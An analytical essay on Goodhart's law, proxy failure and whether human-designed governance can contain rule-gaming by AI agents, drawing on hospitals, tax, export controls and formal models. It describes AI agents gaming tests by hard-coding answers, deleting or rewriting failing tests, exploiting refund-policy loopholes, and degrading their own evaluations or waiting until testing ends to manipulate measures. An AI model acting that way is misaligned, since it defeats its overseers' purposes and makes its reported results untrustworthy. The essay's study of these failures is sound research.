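# Rule-gaming by capable AI agents and the adequacy of governance designed for humans

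## Rules, measures and the AI agents that act under them

Rule-gaming means satisfying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. English hospitals provided a well-documented case in the 2000s, when the government set a four-hour target for emergency department waits. Some hospitals kept new arrivals in ambulances queued outside, where their wait did not yet count. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) retell the case in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, drawing on an earlier study of the health service. By the official count, hospitals saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gap.

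AI systems now carry out long tasks under similar rules, such as tests that their code must pass, company policies and statutes. Some researchers expect these systems to game their rules, as in the ambulance queue example, but faster and more thoroughly than a hospital manager would. This expectation leads easily to the inadequacy claim, that laws, contracts, audits, sanctions and professional norms designed for people cannot keep rule-gaming by capable AI agents within tolerable limits.

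### Why rules use proxies

A rule has to specify something that people can check. The hospital targets were meant to produce prompt and decent care, but no inspector can observe that across a whole country, and no official could fully define it in writing. Waiting time is easy to record. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a purpose, as a test score is for learning or a speed limit is for safe driving.

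People can easily underestimate how hard it is to observe what they want to measure. Thomas and Uminsky describe researchers who searched medical records for the best predictors of a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies came out near the top, though none of these makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed only billing codes for stroke, and to get one, a person has to see a doctor, be able to afford it and have the right tests. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

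Writing a purpose down is a separate difficulty. Someone who could observe everything about a hospital would still have to say how much an hour's wait matters compared with a missed diagnosis. Proxies spare people that work. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth grants that this is a real advantage, because proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. He is concerned with what happens when someone optimizes a proxy as far as possible, and he examines this with a small model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020.

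Neth's worked example can be applied to a hospital. Let x be speed and y be thoroughness, and let the true value of the care be x + y. Resources are limited, so the hospital can only reach combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best it can do is x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the manager is held accountable only for speed, speed rises to about 4.25 and thoroughness falls to zero, for a total of about 4.25. Patients are then worse off if the hospital started at x = y = 3, worth 6, but slightly better off if it started at x = y = 2, worth 4.

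In general, once the maximising of such a proxy converges, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. This holds under the model's assumptions, chiefly that the proxy always rewards more of what it measures and that resources are scarce. Neth notes that true value does not necessarily fall, because much depends on where the floor is. If the floor for thoroughness is 2 instead of 0, the same manager stops at x = 4 and y = 2, with a total of 6. In real regulation, minimum standards set such floors. But a minimum standard of thoroughness is another rule, and enforcing it requires somebody to measure thoroughness, which was the original difficulty.

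### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists ran into the problem with the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to reduce inflation, which they could not set directly, so they adopted targets for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the amount of money in the economy. Each bank chose the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with nominal incomes (incomes not adjusted for inflation). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them anyway, but Charles Goodhart, an economist who became Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had targeted.

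Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper on British monetary management that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to the law. He had noticed the pattern with money, and wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), he recalled the remark as a throwaway joke based on some limited observation, and seemed a little surprised that social scientists had taken it seriously.

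The joke does have a plausible mechanism behind it. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's history, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, commercial banks can offer another that serves much the same purpose but isn't counted. Goodhart's entry adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own behaviour or look away when they see the regulated manipulating the figures. People who cite the law usually leave this out, but any assessment of whether governance can cope with gaming has to allow for regulators who don't want to find it.

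Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion from different material, in versions that go back to 1969. In the mid-1970s he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart because it means that gaming an indicator makes the work itself worse, as well as misinforming whoever reads the indicator.

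Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He observed that people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and hardly any protected the census. He thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on votes and, until recently, little had depended on the census. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test. Most observers found this scandalous, although the contractors' reading of the contract was not absurd.

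The sentence most people now know as Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities, and according to McIntyre she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and applies to much more than money. It is also stronger, since Goodhart said only that regularities tend to collapse, though many targets stay somewhat informative for years. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the failure can happen, including an adversarial one, where another agent with its own goal exploits the proxy.

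### Language-model agents and how they learn

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, with little human involvement. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run a program or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next instruction. This loop continues until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

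The abilities of such agents have changed quickly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time human testers need for them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. The essay also mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person working alone weeks or months. By the autumn the models had improved further. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, those where a computer can check success.

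AI models' judgement has lagged behind their other abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included more open-ended work. In one task, the models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

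This unevenness comes partly from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and a grader (usually a program, sometimes another model) scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the steps in the higher-scoring attempts more probable. This works best where a grader can check answers automatically. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

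Every such grader is a proxy. Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning, by definition, makes a measure the target, so Strathern's sentence describes how the method ordinarily works. The resulting failure is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score from a grader without doing the task that the grader is meant to measure. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of a copy of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever if the rules allowed it to pass.

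Suppose a model must write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the grader runs the function on five lists and checks the results. An honest solution sorts the lists, but a program could instead recognise those five lists and return stored answers without sorting anything. Both programs get full marks, so training strengthens the second as much as the first. On a hard task, where honest attempts mostly fail, the shortcut may be the only behaviour that scores, and then it is the only one that training strengthens. Engineers can catch this particular trick by adding hidden lists, but those lists are still only a sample of what the engineers care about.

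The model can do this without understanding that it is cheating or wanting a high score in any human sense, because training selects whatever behavior scored well. People worry that the habit could outlast the training, so that an agent working in a company would treat an audit or a compliance check the way it once treated the five lists. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

### What governance consists of, and three questions about it

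Governance designed for people relies on written rules, monitoring, sanctions, reputation and norms. Rules set out what people must do. Audits, inspections or surveys check whether they do it, and sanctions such as fines or dismissal punish those who don't. A damaged reputation also hurts violators in later dealings. Norms restrain people where no rule applies or nobody is looking. Even a small loophole, a gap or ambiguity that makes gaming possible, can do serious damage to this system. A manager who uses one has not plainly broken the rule and is therefore hard to sanction. The authorities must then rely on reputation and norms until somebody writes a patch, an amendment that closes the gap.

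People often confuse whether AI agents can game rules with whether they do so unasked, but the two questions need different evidence. To test the first, a researcher can ask a model for a loophole and have lawyers or programmers check its answer. To test the second, the researcher can give a model an ordinary task under a rule with a weak spot, without mentioning loopholes. The answers could easily differ. A model might find gaps in a tax code on request but never use one on its own initiative, while a much weaker model might tamper with its tests whenever it gets stuck.

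Whether institutions can keep up with rule-gaming depends as much on the institutions as on the agents. The English hospitals gamed their targets, but the health service went on treating patients and surveys exposed the discrepancy, so gaming alone does not show that governance has failed. The relevant comparison is between how fast gaming appears and does harm and how fast people notice and respond. Institutions would still face this problem if agents behaved well, because people can ask an agent for a loophole, and an agent that obliges reduces the time, money and expertise needed to find a usable one. In *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, Diakopoulos (2026) discusses an extreme possibility raised by Sadler and Sherburn, in which an agent discovers an unknown flaw in the law that has effects before any court can act and takes a long time to repair.

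## Adversarial Goodhart's law and its relatives

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. An employer who hires by exam score will be somewhat disappointed even if no applicant cheats, because some high scores are luck. Hospital managers who keep ambulances queueing outside to improve recorded waiting times are manipulating the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant separate such cases with a simple model. A regulator wants a high value of some goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and accepts any option whose M reaches a threshold. The effect of raising the threshold on G depends on why M and G differ, and on whether anyone is exploiting the difference.

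### Four ways a proxy can fail

The simplest failure is the regressional variant, which affects every inexact measure. Here the measure M is the goal G plus random error: M = G + normal(μ, σ²). Options with a high M tend to have both a high G and an above-average error, so their G is lower than their M suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the team will probably beat one picked at random, but a coach who expected the players to be as exceptional in skill as in height will be disappointed.

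In the extremal variant, the relationship between M and G changes at extreme values. Formally, G = M + x when M is at most some value a, and G = M + y when M is above a. Someone who has seen only cases below a knows x but has no information about y. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so the usual link between measured wind and damage fails in the worst storms. A formula can fail the same way if it omits terms that are tiny in ordinary cases but large in unusual ones.

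The causal variant arises when the regulator acts on the world instead of choosing among options. M and G may be correlated only because they share a cause or because G causes M, and intervening on M can break that correlation. Carrying an umbrella, for example, does not make it rain. In the formal version, the regulator sets M to a chosen value without changing anything that determines G, so M no longer carries any information about G. If a teacher rewrites the class's grades, for instance, the grades no longer indicate how much the students have learned.

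The adversarial variant has no equation of its own, because the agent exploiting the proxy can use any of the other three mechanisms. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this makes the category too broad to be much use, and that it is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics (its author has since mostly dropped the second objection). The categories do overlap, since the ambulance queue works by manipulating the metric, which is a causal mechanism. But the adversarial category is still useful for thinking about rules, because an opponent can adapt to the better statistics that could correct an honest error.

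### How an opponent exploits a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial cases by whether the regulator gave the agent a reason to care about the metric. If the regulator did not, they call the case adversarial misalignment. The agent has a goal that the regulator does not know about, or is not wary enough of, and uses the regulator's metric to reach it.

The form they work out in detail is named after Campbell's law. The regulator first chooses a metric M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is its goal and X is error that it cannot see. The agent sees this choice and filters the options by its own metric, M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal. To do this, the agent needs to know X. The regulator then selects by M_R from the remaining options.

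Suppose a city scores bids for a contract, and each score is the bid's true quality plus an error that averages zero. The consultant who draws up the shortlist wants a friend's firm to win. The consultant can tell which scores are too high or too low, and shortlists the friend's bids only when their scores are too high and everyone else's only when theirs are too low. If the friend submitted half the bids, the friend also has half the shortlist, so it looks balanced. The city then honestly picks from the top scores. If quality and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 96% of the shortlisted bids scoring above 2 are the friend's. In this example, those bids are no worse on average than the city would have got without the consultant, so a check on quality wouldn't reveal the rigging. If the friend's firm did worse work than its rivals, the city would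 lose quality as well.

In a cobra effect, the regulator again moves first, but this time it offers a reward that changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. The name comes from a story about colonial India, possibly untrue, in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or had never seen vary. The officials assumed that dead cobras came from the wild and overlooked breeding. The Texarkana contractors who taught pupils the test answers fit the same pattern.

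The cobra effect also has a non-causal form, in which the agent responds to the reward only by selecting harder on the metric. A school paid by its average test score might admit only pupils who test well. This selection makes regressional and extremal failures worse, though the school has not tampered with anything.

These cases call for different responses. A regulator that created the motive can withdraw the reward, but this would not have stopped the consultant, whose motive came from elsewhere. An AI model in training resembles the cobra breeder because its developers supply the reward. An AI agent that must pass a safety audit, but that a company has told to cut costs, is closer to the consultant.

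### Why the adversarial form tends to appear last

Demski and Garrabrant claim that the regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial variants appear roughly in that order as optimisation power increases. Optimisation power is how thoroughly a process searches for options that score well. Results are disappointing as soon as anyone selects on an imperfect correlation, but an extremal failure requires a search that reaches unusual options. Adversarial strategies are more complicated still, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough space of possible solutions is bound to contain some.

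Adversarial Goodhart failures would be hard to detect early for two reasons. An opponent with foresight does better to wait until testing is over before manipulating the measure. And if the search itself produces the opponent, the opponent doesn't exist until the search is strong enough, so tests on weaker systems cannot reveal it. A developer might fix the regressional and extremal failures that show up early and wrongly conclude that the measure is safe.

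The ordering is an unproven rule of thumb. It fits best when the optimisation itself produces the opponent. Where capable opponents already exist, adversarial failure can come first. Hospital managers, for example, thought of leaving patients in ambulances without a long search. Language-model agents probably fall in between, because they learn many human tricks from text before reinforcement learning begins.

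### What harder selection does to the goal

Without an opponent, the harm a proxy does depends on the kind of error it contains. Suppose M = G + error, where G and the error are independent standard normal variables, and a decision-maker picks the option with the highest M.

| Number of options | Winner's expected M | Winner's expected G | Expected G with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
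| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's score is half genuine and half luck. In general, the genuine share is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance and G and the error both average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and point out that G must then always rise with M. More searching keeps improving G, though each improvement takes far more searching than the last.

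Their own experiment did not follow this pattern. They trained small reward models, which score a language model's answers, to imitate a larger one that stood in for human raters. They then optimised answers against the small models' scores, either by reinforcement learning or by generating up to 60,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The larger model's rating rose at first and later fell. Normally distributed error cannot produce that fall, so either the errors had a different distribution or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

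Errors can also do great damage when their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose G is still standard normal but the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options then typically scores in the hundreds, nearly all of it error, and its expected G is about 0.006. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a similar result from simulations that picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options. True value rose steadily when the error was normal, but never rose clearly above zero when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has even heavier tails.

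*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the gain can also reverse. In one case, G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to 1/x^β for some β above 3. As selection gets stricter, the expected G first rises, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5, its value with no selection.

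This happens because, once the threshold m is high enough, every option needs a large error to pass, and an option with a lower G needs a slightly larger one. With a power law, options that need larger errors also tend to overshoot the threshold by more. For a given G, the average score of the options that pass is m + (m − G)/(β − 2), which is higher when G is lower, so a higher score among the top scorers is a sign of lower quality. As m grows further, G barely affects the chance of passing, and the selection is close to random.

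As a rough rule for such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if M and G have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995, which few measures of anything people care about reach.

If the error is independent of G, however, selection cannot leave the regulator worse off on average than picking at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where selection does worse than random because the error depends on G. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, but its tail is heavier when G is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected G of the selected option falls without limit.

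### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence more systematically. They distinguish four outcomes as selection on M becomes ever stronger.

| Outcome | Effect of ever harder selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | M stays informative and G goes to its maximum |
| Benign | M stops being informative among the top options, but G still goes to its maximum |
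| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | G goes to its minimum |

The benign case is new. It shows that Strathern's version of the law can be true without any harm, because M can stop being a good measure among the top candidates while selecting on it is still the right choice. The definition of "strong" has also changed. In the 2024 paper, it meant a negative correlation between M and G among the top options. Under the 2025 definition, the independent power-law case is only weak, because G returns to its average and goes no lower.

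Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the outcome is benign even when the two are correlated. The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the goal G has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and options with a low G tend to have large errors. Hard selection then pushes the expected G towards 0 in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the selection threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected G to a quarter if b is 3, and to an eighth if b is 4. Because a lighter tail makes the outcome worse in this example, a regulator cannot judge the danger from the thickness of the tail alone, and also needs to know where the large errors occur. If poor performers put the most effort into looking good, the errors would be largest where quality is lowest, as they are here.

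### Is the harmful case the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers cannot write down human preferences completely, so the proxy always differs from the goal. They say that avoiding the strong regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

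The first step is hard to dispute, but the steps about tails are weaker. The stated condition is stricter than mathematically necessary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also work through a case where G lies between 0 and 1, so it has no tail, while the error is exponential and has one. The expected G rises to a plateau and stays there, so further optimisation is useless but does no damage.

A heavy tail needs one error that can become extremely large, or errors that compound. Many neglected dimensions are not enough, because the sum of many small independent errors is usually close to normal, which is the mild case. Feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with true user satisfaction.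 The version that scored highest on the measure had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They call the example suggestive but not compelling, which seems right for a toy model with one user.

The results also describe what happens in the limit, whereas real optimisation is finite. In one example where goal and error both follow power laws, optimisation becomes harmful only at a selectivity of about one in four million. With a bounded goal and a similar level of error, it becomes harmful at around the top 1%. The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that if the tails are lighter than a power law, picking the best of n answers avoids the severe form of the problem, but reinforcement learning that only penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour does not.

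Capping scores, as a test does at 100%, would not solve the problem if the true outcome can be extremely bad. The gap between a good score and a disaster is then enormous, and the error has a heavy tail because the goal does. This argument gives good reason to look for harm and to leave a margin of safety. But Maier and colleagues say that nobody can observe the tail of the error, and ignorance about the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. They have shown that the harmful case is possible, and Gao and colleagues observed a decline in practice, but neither result shows that it is the default.

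### Selection against an opponent

All of these results concern blind selection, in which the errors come from a fixed distribution and using M to choose does not change the options. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they did not consider malicious or adversarial players, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open whether bad actors could feed in data that makes the tail heavier. An opponent who knows M can choose an error instead of drawing one at random.

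In the earlier example of 1,000 options with normal error, the winner's expected G is 2.3. If the owner of one ordinary option finds a way to add ten points to its score, that option wins almost every time, and the winner's expected G falls to about zero. The regulator's past data would have shown a reassuringly thin tail of errors. The damage depends on how large an error an opponent can produce and how hard that error is to find, and past errors may be a poor guide to either.

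A safeguard against blind errors can fail for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options instead of taking the best one. If the average error in the set is at most c, the chosen option's expected overestimate is at most c/f, however heavy the tail of the error distribution. With an average error of 0.01 and a choice from the top 1%, the bound is 1. The bound holds even if nobody knows where the errors are, but somebody has to know that the set is trustworthy, and an opponent who can add or alter options undermines that.

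Gao and colleagues reasonably left adversarial strategies out of their 2022 analysis because they judged their models, from the GPT-3 series, too weak to use them. They warned that their curves might break down once models became capable of such strategies. They also found that a model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence that exploitation does not automatically grow with size, though they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes large models that learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying aim. This falls short of deliberate manipulation, but the 2022 judgement was about weak models and should not be applied to current ones.

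### A threshold for attacking the evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, ask when an agent would go beyond gaming an evaluation and start to degrade it. In their model, a task has N aspects of quality, the evaluation covers only K of them, and the agent has limited effort. Each aspect has some worth w to the principal (whoever the agent works for), and those the evaluation covers also earn a reward r. The agent values a covered aspect at λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one at (1 − λ)w, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the principal's purpose.

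Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an uncovered aspect than the principal would want, and generally puts in less, which leaves the principal worse off. They acknowledge that this is a version of a result the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. The result applies to hospital managers as well as to AI agents, so by itself it gives no reason to expect worse from AI.

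The other main proof starts from the fact that an agent with T tools has to use each one correctly and combine them correctly, and the number of pairs grows roughly with T². If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero as the number of tools grows.

The paper's further claim that gaming then becomes worse without bound does not follow. In this model, an agent that nobody evaluates divides its effort exactly as the principal would, because the factor 1 − λ shrinks every weight equally. Suppose every w and r is 1, λ is one half, and quality is the square root of effort. The principal loses about 5.7% of the achievable value when the evaluation covers a third of the aspects, 3.5% when it covers a tenth, and 0.5% when it covers a hundredth. Shrinking coverage may well be dangerous for reasons outside the model, such as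 an agent with bad goals of its own.

Wang and Huang present the threshold as a conjecture. Below some capability level B*, the agent would spend its whole budget on the task, and above it the agent would spend part of the budget on making its work harder to assess. They call these the Goodhart and Campbell regimes, though Manheim and Garrabrant use Campbell's name differently. They also conjecture a capability trap just above the threshold, where a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off.

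They reason that extra effort on the task brings diminishing returns, so at some point manipulation yields more. They assume that evaluators see no more, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They also say that they have not verified a condition on how the net benefit of manipulation changes with capability, which a full proof would need. Moreover, under the payoff used in their proofs, an agent that escapes evaluation on some aspect loses the reward for it, so degrading the evaluation would never benefit the agent. The threshold needs some additional gain from gaming, which they mention but do not derive.

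*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent attacks its evaluator. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy's specification is astronomically long, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities can still improve on the status quo. The result is proved, but only for agents that maximise a proxy, which trained language models may not do.

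Researchers could test the conjectured threshold by giving agents of different capability the same evaluation and measuring how much effort each spends on misleading it. A sudden rise in that effort at some capability level would support Wang and Huang's conjecture. If weak agents already mislead their evaluators a little and stronger agents do so steadily more, there is probably no threshold, and tests on weaker agents would give more warning than the conjecture implies.

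## Gaming a rule, breaking it, and following a bad one

Anyone counting how often agents mislead an evaluator or otherwise cheat must first decide which acts to count. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to show how unclear even a short rule can be. It can also illustrate four ways to conflict with a rule's purpose. Suppose the council made the rule to keep visitors safe.

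A driver who takes a car through a park that bans vehicles commits a breach, an act that the rule plainly forbids. A courier firm games the rule if it sends riders through at speed on electric skateboards because its lawyer thinks a skateboard isn't a vehicle. If the council meant to ban bicycles too, a cyclist who believes that "vehicle" means a motor vehicle has honestly misread the rule. A gatekeeper who turns away an ambulance is faithfully obeying a badly drafted rule.

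| Conduct | Do the words allow it? | Does it serve the purpose? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Yes, or arguably | No | A patch, or a general rule against gaming |
| Breach | No | Usually not | Enforcement |
| Honest misreading | Unclear | Sometimes | Clearer wording |
| Faithful obedience to a bad rule | Yes, and they may require it | No | Redrafting, or room for exceptions |

The courier firm and the gatekeeper both follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, but they would respond differently to an amendment. If the council exempted ambulances, the gatekeeper would open the gate, whereas if it banned skateboards, the firm would look for another way around the rule. Researchers can run the same test on an AI agent, without settling whether a model has intentions, by closing one gap and seeing whether the agent looks for another. If it does, that is good evidence of gaming,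 but its failure to do so is weaker evidence of good faith, because it may have found no other gap.

### Tax, tests and refunds

Tax authorities have long had to make these distinctions. *Tax gaps* (2025), from the British tax authority HMRC, describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Evasion, such as hiding income, breaks the law, and TaxWatch's *Tax fraud gap 2021* notes that such dishonesty can lead to criminal charges. Paying into a pension to reduce a tax bill is neither, since Parliament offered the relief to encourage saving.

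HMRC estimates that avoidance made up only 1% of the tax that went unpaid in 2023–24, or £0.7 billion. It attributes 14% to evasion, 15% to simple error, 31% to failure to take reasonable care, and 12% to "legal interpretation", where the taxpayer and HMRC read the law differently.

These figures, which make gaming look like a minor problem, depend heavily on how officials classify each case. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure to come to terms with the tax gap* (2018) complained that HMRC had chosen not to measure newer kinds of avoidance, and that the legal interpretation category had grown as a result. One of HMRC's own examples of a difference in interpretation is how a group of companies allocates its profits, and surely only some of those disagreements are honest.

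The same act by an AI agent can game a rule or break one, depending on what the agent was told to do. Suppose a programming agent has instructions to make all the tests pass, and it deletes one that fails. If nobody forbade this, the agent has gamed the instructions, because it followed their wording but defeated their purpose, which was to get working code. If the instructions also said to leave the tests alone, the agent has broken them.

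The two cases support different conclusions about the agent. In the first, it may have poor judgement about what people want, and may be taking its instructions as literally as the gatekeeper. That doesn't excuse the agent in the second case, though it may have lost track of the instruction during a long task. Some tests should be deleted, for example because they check a feature the team has removed. An agent that keeps such a test because of a blanket ban on deleting tests is following a bad rule. The ban may not end the gaming either, since an agent that cannot delete a test might rewrite it so that it always passes.

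Refunds are harder still. In τ²-bench, a benchmark that has AI agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy, the airline lets passengers cancel a flight only under certain conditions, one of which is that the flight is business class. It also lets any passenger change cabin, even those on basic economy, the cheapest ticket. An agent could therefore suggest that a basic economy passenger upgrade to business, cancel, and collect the refund. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) lists this among the policy's gaps because the policy does not specify whether a "business flight" is one booked as business or one that is business now.

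Whether the agent would be gaming the policy depends on what the airline is selling. If a business fare partly pays for flexibility, the passenger has bought the right to cancel. But if the refund includes the cost of the upgrade, the passenger gets for free the flexibility that the airline meant to charge for. The policy does not state its purpose, so neither the agent nor anyone grading it can tell from the text whether this is gaming. The safest course would be to describe the plan to a supervisor and ask whether it is allowed.

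### When the rule is at fault

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to achieve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, which distinguishes what designers want, what they specify, and what the system does. In reward hacking, for example, a system does what its designers specified but not what they wanted.

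In law, the three corresponding things are a rule's purpose, its text, and its effects once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it. A rule can fail by covering too little or too much. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars covered too much, because its definition of an autonomous vehicle included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. An official who applied it faithfully would have put much of the car market under rules meant for driverless cars, and the legislature had to replace it.

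The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed in the other direction. Record companies had argued for years that home taping was illegal, and equipment makers disagreed. The US Congress settled the dispute by allowing consumers to make copies but including a royalty in the price of digital recording equipment. It also wanted to stop people from making digital copies of copies.

Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become standard household equipment, and it passed an Act with detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices". A device counted only if it could copy "digital musical recordings", which the Act defined to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied music only from hard drives. The judges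 recognised that any manufacturer could now escape the Act by passing music through a computer, which would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they thought the wording was too plain to read any other way. The Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

This proxy stopped serving its purpose because of a wrong prediction about technology. Nothing in the article's account suggests that the Rio's maker designed the player to escape the Act. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The department took a year, until October 2023, to announce a rule against those versions. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the next line, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

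Repeatedly updating a rule may not fix it if it relies on a poor proxy. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of computers above 195 MTOPS, a measure of processing speed. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the limit six times, to 85,000 MTOPS in 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The controls stayed in force until 2006.

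The article advises drafters to use fewer proxies where they can. Its example is the Sherman Act, the basis of US antitrust law, which simply declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. Where a proxy is unavoidable, drafters should acknowledge it as one and state its purpose in the text, perhaps with an instruction to interpret every provision in light of that purpose. The article also recommends regular reviews and quick amendments.

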